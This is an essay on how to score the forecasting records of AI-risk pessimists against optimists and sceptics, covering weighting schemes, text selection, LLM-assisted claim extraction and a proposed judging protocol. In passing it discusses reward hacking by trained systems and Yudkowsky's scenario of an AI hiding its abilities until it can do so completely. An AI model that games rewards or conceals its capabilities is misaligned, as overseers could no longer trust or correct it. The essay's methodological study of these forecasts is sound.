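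| How much would computing power matter? | A midsize cluster could be enough: −1 | Empty | It made deep learning practical, but more would not be enough: 0 | Cheap hardware makes old methods work: +1 | A great deal, along with better algorithms |
| Would language come before superintelligence? | Empty | Empty | Deep learning was unsuited to it: −1 | AIs would use Cyc well before ordinary writing: −1 | Yes |
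| Would trained systems game or defy instructions? | Empty | Reward hacking would become more common: +1 | Empty | Empty | Gaming is common |

The total for a corpus is *S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is its score on question *i* and *wᵢ* is that question's weight. Someone mainly interested in how AI would develop might count the first two questions three times and the others once (the growth weighting). Someone mainly interested in what the systems would be like might count the first two once and the others three times (the behaviour weighting).

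Yudkowsky's total is 3(−1) + 3(−1) = −6 under the growth weighting and −2 under the behaviour weighting. Hanson's is 3(1) + 3(1) + 1(−1) = 5 under the growth weighting and −1 under the behaviour weighting. Christiano's corpus gets 4 and Marcus gets −4 under both.

| Pairing | Growth weighting | Behaviour weighting | Does the result flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky against Marcus | Marcus by 2 | Yudkowsky by 2 | Yes |
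| Yudkowsky against Hanson | Hanson by 11 | Hanson by 1 | No |
| Christiano's corpus against Marcus | Christiano by 8 | Christiano by 8 | No |
| Christiano's corpus against Hanson | Hanson by 1 | Christiano by 5 | Yes |

The optimists win three of the four pairings under the growth weighting, and the pessimists win three under the behaviour weighting.

With equal weights, Yudkowsky and Marcus tie at −2, and Christiano's corpus beats Hanson by 2 to 1. If the first two questions each have weight *k* and the others have weight 1, Christiano's corpus scores *k* + 1 and Hanson scores 2*k* − 1, so Hanson leads when *k* is greater than 2. Hanson's win over Yudkowsky reverses if language and gaming each count more than four times as much as the other two questions.

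Christiano's corpus scores higher than Marcus's under any weighting that counts speed, language or gaming at all, because Christiano's has no negative scores and Marcus's has no positive ones. But this result partly reflects hindsight. Anyone assembling a pessimist corpus in 2026 knows that reward hacking became common, which is a reason to include a paper that predicted it.

### What else can reverse the result

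Small changes to a question can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the first question asked how soon powerful AI would arrive instead of how suddenly. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts and Christiano's texts give no date, so both cells become empty. Hanson goes from +1 to −1, because he expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as taking "decades or centuries". Marcus stays at −1. The pessimists now win three of the four pairings under the growth weighting, which had favoured the optimists by the same margin. They win all four under the behaviour weighting.

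The verdict depends just as much on how the question about gaming is worded. If it asked whether trained systems would be unreliable, Marcus would gain a point for his warnings that small changes could fool them, and he would beat Yudkowsky under both weightings. This broader question would still be fair to the pessimists, since Amodei and colleagues also worried about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

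The choice of dates can change what an author appears to have predicted. If the judge asks how soon AI would arrive and includes texts going back to 2001, Yudkowsky's corpus includes his forecast of an AI beyond human level by 2020. His empty cell becomes a −1, and Marcus again scores higher than him under the growth weighting.

A later cut-off helps Yudkowsky. When he and Christiano argued about "Takeoff speeds" in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's account of what believers in a fast takeoff expected. In his own main scenario, the economy grows by about 5 per cent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought that regulation would slow the use of self-driving cars and similar inventions, and that an AI that could partly hide its abilities might wait until it could hide them completely.

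If we judge his view of speed by these remarks instead of the 2008 posts, ordinary growth and gradual improvement in 2026 no longer count against him. His −1 becomes a 0, so he beats Marcus under both weightings and ties with Hanson under the behaviour weighting. A defender could say he had clarified his position, while a critic could say he had made it impossible to refute until it was too late to matter. Either way, the two sets of texts need separate scores.

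The verdict also depends on which camp a text is assigned to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may not belong with the pessimists. It says that AI is likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity" and that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. A judge could reasonably class it with the optimists who treated safety as an engineering problem. If the judge moves the paper to Hanson's side and treats Christiano's broader fears as unresolved, Hanson wins under both weightings, by 6 to 3 and by 2 to 1, even though nobody has changed their mind about reward hacking or who predicted it.

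Adding a text to one author's corpus can have a similar effect. If Yudkowsky's essay about wishes earned him a point on gaming, he would move ahead of Hanson under the behaviour weighting, by 1 to −1. It's debatable whether the essay deserves the point, since he later insisted that its example wasn't about AI.

Some good predictions belong to neither camp. In 2008 a commenter under *Hard Takeoff* suggested that a working AI would have fairly little code, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned values and connections, as in a neural network. This describes modern AI better than most of what the debaters wrote. The commenter doubted that such a mind could easily understand and redesign itself, but thought it might still build a better successor. Few judges would think to include a comment like this, and it would be hard to say which side deserves credit for it.

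### Questions on which both sides were right

Subtracting one total from another nearly always produces a winner, even if the authors hardly disagreed. The texts chosen for Christiano and Hanson share only one question, how suddenly AI would improve, and both men gave the same answer. Christiano then gains a point on AI systems gaming their rewards, while Hanson gains one on computing power and loses one on language. The points they gained are compatible, because AI companies can need huge amounts of computing power to train systems that game their rewards. The result depends on how much the judge cares about subjects that only one of them discussed.

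Yudkowsky and Marcus have two questions in common, and neither did well on them. Yudkowsky scores higher under the behaviour weighting because Marcus made a bad prediction about language, while Yudkowsky's corpus contains no predictions about language. This is an example of the bias Ngo complained about, which rewards authors for not making predictions.

The table also gives little support to the idea of two opposing camps. On speed, Christiano and Hanson have been right so far and Yudkowsky and Marcus wrong, so each side has one success and one failure. Only the optimists said anything clear about language, and only the pessimists did about gaming. Computing power was the only topic of direct disagreement where an optimist did better and no pessimist text also succeeded.

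The verdict still depends on the weighting when each camp is judged as a whole. If a judge averages the scores of the filled cells within each camp, the optimists lead by 2.5 points under the growth weighting and the pessimists lead by 4.5 under the behaviour weighting. Averaging also hides Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about speed, because scores of −1 and +1 average to 0, just as two mixed results would.

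### Retrospectives that reached different conclusions

Published judgements differ for similar reasons. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope wrote a critique of Yudkowsky, who had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent and thought Yudkowsky's pessimism was badly miscalibrated.

Much of the critique concerns evolution. Yudkowsky often cites the gap between what evolution selected humans for and what they want as evidence that training may leave an AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Pope replied that evolution works on the genome, which sets up a person's ability to learn, and each child must then learn about the world afresh. Training works directly on what the AI has learned. A modern person is therefore more like a new copy of an AI trained on different data than like a trained AI in a new situation. If Pope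 is right, we can learn little from human history about how a trained AI will behave when its circumstances change. That is a serious objection to one of Yudkowsky's arguments, but it doesn't establish whether a forecast was right or wrong.

Pope also criticized Yudkowsky's record. In an older essay, Yudkowsky had ridiculed people who expected a neural network to think because it resembled the brain. He wrote that they might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope for it to walk. Pope took this as a sign that Yudkowsky had doubted deep learning. On that reading, the best-known pessimist made much the same mistake as the capability sceptics. Yudkowsky was attacking a bad reason for expecting networks to work, and he could do that without denying that they would work. But he also wrote that when people build such a network "nothing happens", which sounds a lot like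 a forecast.

Another of Pope's examples was about generative adversarial networks, a method for training AIs to produce images. Yudkowsky assumed that they didn't work on the first attempt, and used them to argue that complicated ideas for making AI safe wouldn't either. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day. This is a clear error, and it bears on Yudkowsky's sense of how hard machine learning is. But it is one example that Pope selected, so it can't show how often Yudkowsky's intuitions are wrong.

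Even with a recent interview to work from, Pope misread Yudkowsky as denying that current AIs get smarter during training. Yudkowsky replied that he meant GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it. Pope then argued that this claim was also mistaken, because developers could let models keep learning during use but mostly choose not to.

The recent defences of the pessimists' record concern different texts and questions. Matthews praised early speculation about advanced AI in general. Asterisk's interviewer praised Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. That forecast came after GPT-3, and any corpus ending in 2019 would exclude it. Pope could accept both judgements and still think Yudkowsky misunderstands how neural networks learn.

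Pope's critique is also much weaker against Christiano's corpus. Yudkowsky had used people's love of ice cream, which didn't exist when humans evolved, as an example of a goal that evolution did not select for. Pope's simpler explanation was that eating ice cream triggers the brain's reward system, so people learn to want more of it. Pope concluded that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions, but admitted that this isn't easy because they often use a learned reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards. Amodei and colleagues had described that difficulty in 2016 as one of the causes of reward hacking.

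## Ways to draw a fairer sample of texts

Pope wrote about Yudkowsky because he disagreed with him, and Asterisk interviewed Kokotajlo after his forecast had come to look good. A judge can avoid choosing people for reasons like these by following a rule that ignores how their predictions turned out. 1a3orn did this within a single debate by using one fixed document. Broader rules can also determine whom to score, which of their claims to count, and whose writing to include in the sample.

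### Choosing people by a rule

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply, which he took from the economist Tyler Cowen, was to ask how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and not just those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He glanced at some of their predictions to check that they were relevant, and said he hadn't tried this with anyone else and discarded the results.

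In 2022 Arb Research scored the three men for him. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and ignored their fiction. It gave each prediction two points if clearly right, one if ambiguous or a near miss, and none if clearly wrong. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Nearly all the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. In 1964, for instance, Asimov expected people to use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

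Asimov got about half of his predictions right. Clarke's rate was similar, though his successes impressed Karnofsky less, and Heinlein's was about 35 per cent. Karnofsky thought the record looked "fine" overall.

The same year, the software engineer Dan Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that they all had poor records. Only three had made enough checkable predictions for the percentage correct to be useful. Several others were too vague or wrote mostly about dates that haven't arrived.

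| Person | How the judge chose them | Scored by | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | "Big Three" of science fiction | Arb | about 50% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | "Big Three" of science fiction | Arb | about 50% |
| Robert Heinlein | "Big Three" of science fiction | Arb | about 35% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | Wikipedia's list | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list | Luu | 7% |
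| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia's list | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu's memory | Luu | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Luu's memory | Luu | 100% |

The gap of more than 40 percentage points between Asimov and Kurzweil could come from the choice of people or from stricter scoring. Kurzweil's record helps somewhat in telling these apart because several people have scored it. Volunteers on LessWrong rated 105 of his predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Stuart Armstrong reported the results and pooled all the ratings, 12 per cent of which were "true", and Karnofsky relied on his totals. Luu objected that the pooled figure meant little because the volunteers had rated different predictions. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 rounded to "true". Another reader used the same data and got six by taking the median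 rating and 14 by taking the most common one.

Kurzweil was right between 3 and 13 per cent of the time, depending on how a judge combines the ratings. Karnofsky also gave him credit for "weakly true" ratings, which widens the range. But even 13 per cent is far below Asimov's score, so most of the gap probably comes from whom each judge chose and how far ahead those people looked. Asimov looked 36 years ahead on average, while the volunteers were checking what Kurzweil had expected within about 20. Kurzweil's typical mistake was to expect things too soon. To separate the causes properly, Luu would have to score Asimov, or Arb would have to score Kaku.

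The difference in standards shows more in the judges' wording. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", and Luu considered it very bad. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people could make non-obvious predictions that sometimes came true, while Luu wanted to know which methods worked, so he was unimpressed by predictions that came true for the wrong reason. For example, Dixon correctly said that software would always have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new chips.

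Scoring standards matter far more when admirers score the predictions. A supporter credited Kurzweil with 127 correct or "essentially correct" predictions out of 147 (86 per cent), while Luu scored the same list at 7 per cent.

Arb's scores also needed correction. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net and an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb at first marked this correct because planes have autopilots. A reader objected, and Arb changed the score to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the prediction was clearly wrong. The same reader thought Arb had been too harsh on Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come in much less than 50 years, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that the passage was about ordinary people retiring to the Moon. That seems right, and a judge who had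 read only the quoted sentence would not have known it. Arb paid small bounties for such corrections, which is a cheap way to find mistakes.

Neither rule for choosing people was completely independent of outcomes. One reader suggested that science fiction may become a classic partly because its future still looks believable, in which case the Big Three would be better forecasters than most writers of their time. The same reader offered C. S. Lewis as a counterexample, since his picture of life on other planets now seems ridiculous. Wikipedia's list may have the opposite bias, since people probably become well-known futurists by saying bold things. Luu found nobody with a good record on that list, so he added some better predictors from memory, which he admitted could introduce several biases. Caplan's perfect score came mostly from cautious bets against other people's bad predictions, so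 it doesn't mean he foresaw twice as much as Asimov.

### Counting every claim

A rule for choosing authors still leaves the judge to decide which of their claims to score. Scoring every claim removes that decision. davegoldblatt (2026) tried this in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, using the language models Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Gary Marcus had published since May 2022. The models scored the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than not on the claims that could be checked, and did best when he pointed to specific technical faults.

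The results varied a lot by subject. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage, the dataset's author reported that the evidence supported 57 per cent of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but contradicted 41 per cent of 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble. The evidence also strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as the evidence against them grew.

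Marcus's overall hit rate therefore depends on how often he repeated himself. If an author makes *nᵢ* claims on subject *i* and a share *sᵢ* of them are right, the overall rate is Σ*nᵢsᵢ* / Σ*nᵢ*. Claims about hallucination count almost twice as much as claims about the bubble because Marcus made more of them. An author who made one correct claim 120 times and 20 different false claims once each would score 86 per cent, although only one of the 21 distinct claims was right.

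Repetition also makes a dataset look more informative than it is. Suppose the outcomes of any two claims on the same subject have a correlation of *ρ*. Then *n* claims carry only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 120 claims about hallucination carry about as much information as two independent claims. A judge could merge the repeated claims, but that would hide what Marcus chose to emphasise, so it is better to report the totals both before and after merging.

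Easy claims can distort the total just as much. Readers on Hacker News found that the models had marked two of Marcus's safest remarks as "supported": that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, and that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, wasn't sentient. Few people would have disputed either. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,218 claims were this safe and 95 per cent of them were right, while only 40 per cent of the rest were. Marcus's overall rate would be 65 per cent, even though most of his riskier claims had failed.

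In his 2026 review of the AI critic Ed Zitron's predictions, Luu left out those that were almost certain to come true. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. A hostile list on Reddit quoted only the part about collapse and counted the prediction as a failure. Luu thought this was wrong, but he didn't count it as a success either, because a company that is losing money must do one or the other.

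Trivial predictions can hide important failures even when forecasts are scored by probability. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If someone makes ten important predictions with 99 per cent confidence and all ten fail, but also makes 990 trivial ones with 99.9 per cent confidence and all come true, their score is about 0.01. That is far better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50 per cent to everything. A judge has to remove the trivial claims or rate their difficulty, as Arb did, and both require judgement.

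It is also hard to check how the models reached their verdicts on Marcus. Claude relied on its own judgement for the main scores and kept no record of its sources. ChatGPT compared 164 broader themes with documents published by AI companies, which are unlikely to confirm criticism of themselves. No human verified the results. The dataset's author accepted most of this, and said the dataset was useful for showing patterns across groups of claims but not for settling individual ones. That is fair, but the patterns depend on the individual scores, and if Claude scored obvious claims too generously, it would have raised the totals for whole groups.

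Even perfect scores for these posts would be little evidence of how well sceptics predicted before 2020. By May 2022 Marcus had seen GPT-3 and could describe the faults of existing chatbots, whereas in 2018 he had to guess what future systems would be unable to do. His emphasis had also changed. In 2018 his main complaint was that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* quotes his Twitter profile, which said he had warned everyone in 2022 that "scaling would run out", meaning that making models bigger would stop helping. A judge who wants to know whether the capability sceptics foresaw the 2020s needs earlier texts, such as his 2018 paper and the list of questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, which the dataset leaves out.

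### Seven predictions, read closely

Oliver Habryka's review of Marcus's predictions for 2024 has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Marcus made seven predictions, said he got all seven right, and asked Habryka for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted events better. This test is useful because a prediction deserves little credit if it is so vague that its opposite also seems true.

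| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models as good as GPT-4 | 0.35 | He counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | Arguable, but leaning towards Marcus |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
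| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies were adopting AI very fast |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia, the chip maker, earned huge profits |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought a judge could reasonably give Marcus four, and that five would be a stretch.

Marcus called the review uncharitable, because he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everybody thought it was imminent, and it didn't appear in 2024. He has a point, since a prediction market in January 2024 gave GPT-5 a 76 per cent chance of arriving before 2025. But he had also written "no massive advance", and in late 2024 OpenAI announced models that reason at length before answering and do much better in mathematics and programming. Half a point seems fair, which would bring the total to 3.75. Marcus also objected that companies which had only tried AI hadn't adopted it. Some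 readers agreed with him, while Habryka had read "modest" as describing the adoption itself, not how long it would last.

Habryka gave his reasons, so Marcus and everyone else could see where they disagreed, which nobody can do with the 2,218 claims. But with only seven predictions, changing the judgment on two of them can move the result by 29 percentage points. Marcus said he would welcome a balanced investigation of his predictions over time, going back to a 1998 article on how systems fail when new data differ from their training data. Such an investigation would also be much more useful to someone studying pre-2020 scepticism.

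### Letting a model find the predictions

Extracting predictions by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so few judges will repeat it for dozens of authors. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether a language model could do part of the work, using a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored.

Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. OpenAI's o1 model found 15, some of which were parts of the same Arb prediction. The model's list covered ten of Arb's 14, and it gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. Spicer thought the model had merged two of the four it missed, a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", with other predictions about space. The other two concerned birth rates, and the model may have skipped them because he had told it to look only for predictions about technology.

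The number of predictions the model found also changed each time Spicer ran it. An older model, GPT-4o, found from 6 to 17 in the same article, and o1 found between 12 and 17. A judge who can rerun a model and keep the list they like best regains much of the freedom that automation was meant to remove. The judge can prevent this by fixing the instructions and the number of runs in advance, and keeping every prediction that appears in most of the runs.

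Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, which accounts for some of the agreement. Agreement with Arb also doesn't make a score correct, as Heinlein's radar net shows. The automation didn't cover the slowest job, collecting the texts, which took Arb five of its eight weeks. A model that did everything else instantly would therefore make the project only 1.6 times as fast.

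Spicer also scored Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" by hand, using Arb's scale. The essay is a good test of the method because it describes each year separately. Of the 35 predictions he found for 2022 to 2024, 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. (A reader noticed that his original totals for the last two groups were each one too low.) The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The average score is about 1.34 out of 2, compared with 0.82 for Asimov, but Kokotajlo was predicting at most three years ahead.

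Spicer spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has worked with Kokotajlo. Lifland may well have improved them, but a judge who consults one of the author's collaborators should also consult a critic. Kokotajlo had offered the essay as one way events might go, so a wrong prediction counts less against him than it would against someone who had made a firm forecast.

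Spicer then had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model without web access, score the 2022 and 2023 predictions. Its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 points on the two-point scale. Based on his own counts for those years, marking every prediction right would have given an average difference of only about 0.47. The model also scored a prediction about 2030 as if that year had already passed.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Luu wrote in 2026 that fact checks by language models had been nearly useless a year earlier but were now "halfway decent". When he asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions, without telling it to look for hits or misses, it still misread some of the posts. Most of these errors would have made Zitron look wrong, so they wouldn't have cancelled out over a long list. Luu caught them by reading the posts himself.

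Using several models helps, though they often disagree. Jordanov reports in *Study Finds 67% Disagreement Rate Among Top AI Models on Real-World Fact-Checks* that five leading models failed to reach the same verdict on 67 per cent of 1,000 claims that people had submitted for checking. Models that are usually right could still disagree this often. If five judges each had an independent 80 per cent chance of correctly calling a claim true or false, they would all agree only 33 per cent of the time. A human judge can use the disagreements to decide which claims to read.

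Spicer asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whose record he should examine next. One reader said he could name Gary Marcus, but only because Marcus disagreed with him and would probably look bad. He preferred a roughly random choice of people who had made predictions about AI but weren't famous for them, and said he wouldn't show a policymaker anything cherry-picked. Another reader wanted the exact wording of every prediction, or at least a large random sample. A member of the project agreed that any ranking of many thinkers should cover a good range, but wanted to begin with the people whose records readers would find most useful. Those people are likely to be famous, so the first reports from such a project would have the bias toward famous people that the first reader hoped to avoid.

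### Surveying a whole literature

A judge can avoid choosing people by searching for everything written on a subject. For example, people who doubt forecasts of global warming often say that scientists in the 1970s agreed the Earth was about to cool, and they usually quote magazine articles such as Newsweek's "The Cooling World" (1975). Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, checked that claim against the scientific papers of the time.

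They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal Nature and the journal library JSTOR for papers published from 1965 to 1979. Their search terms included "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling". They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject, which made the search more complete but harder for others to repeat exactly. They classified each paper by whether it predicted, implied or supported future cooling, warming, or neither.

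Seven papers pointed to cooling, 20 were neutral and 44 pointed to warming. The cooling papers also received only 12 per cent of the citations, so this small group wasn't dominant. For cooling to come out ahead, the search would have had to miss at least 38 more cooling papers than warming ones. A few debatable classifications couldn't change that result, but one or two can easily change a verdict based on seven predictions.

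The same method could test claims about the AI camps, such as that pessimists before 2020 generally expected a sudden leap. Someone could search LessWrong, MIRI's publications and the main AI journals for discussions of how fast AI would improve, and classify each text as expecting a sudden rise, a gradual one, or neither. This would give better evidence of what the camp wrote than any exemplar could, and would cover years without opinion surveys.

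Drawing a fair sample would be harder for AI risk than it was for climate science, because climate researchers published their forecasts in journals, while much of the argument about AI risk took place on blogs and in private. The search terms could also favour one side. A search for "FOOM" will mostly find people who had read Yudkowsky, and it might miss a researcher who dismissed the idea in a sentence without any of the usual terms. A count of texts also gives more weight to people who wrote a lot, so the judge should count authors as well.

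Peterson and his colleagues examined what scientists had said, not whether they were right. Anyone judging a camp's predictions also has to score the texts, and so faces the same difficulties with wording that Arb and Habryka had.

### A protocol for judging two camps

The trials above suggest the following procedure for comparing the pessimists with the alignment optimists. The project would be about the same size as Arb's.

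1. Define each camp by what its members wrote at the time. This costs little except arguments over borderline cases such as Christiano, whom the judge can include in one version and leave out of another. People who held a view but never wrote it down will still be missing.

2. List the sampling frame, meaning every text or author the judge could have chosen, and publish the search rule that produced it. Then draw texts at random, with a limit on how many can come from one author. This is the most expensive step. If about half of each camp's predictions came true, 50 independent predictions per camp would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference between them. Getting the margin down to ten points takes about 190 per camp. Random draws also can't correct for a search that missed the blogs where one side did most of its writing.

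3. Set the cut-off date by an event in the world and use the earliest surviving version of each text. This is nearly free, but any date will suit somebody. If the cut-off is the end of 2019, it excludes Marcus's list of GPT-2 failures by a few weeks, while the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 would let the list in. The judge can score the texts near the boundary separately and show whether they matter.

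4. Let each side nominate texts, because a random sample may miss the ones that people acted on. Each side should name, say, five texts for its own camp and five for the other. The judge then has a friendly and a hostile corpus for each camp, which makes four pairings. It may be hard to find people whom both sides accept as representatives. They will also know which predictions came true, and the hostile lists will contain mostly failures, which reveal little about an author's overall accuracy. Requiring evidence that people cited each text before the cut-off would limit this, but it would also favour famous texts.

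5. Fix the questions, their weights and the treatment of repeated or easy claims before scoring anything. Two people should then score each prediction separately and publish the passage and their reasons. Models can do a first pass if someone checks their readings against the original texts. This roughly doubles the scoring work, and it still can't make the weights blind, since everyone involved knows what happened after 2020. Asking each side for its own weights and using both sets at least shows how much they matter.

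6. Report the verdict for the random sample and for all four pairings, under each set of weights. With two sets of weights that makes ten results. If the pessimists lead in nine of them, the choice of texts probably isn't producing the verdict, but if they lead in five, it probably is. The extra calculations are cheap once the scores exist. The main weakness is that someone who wants a particular winner can still quote the one result they like, and most of their readers won't look up the other nine.
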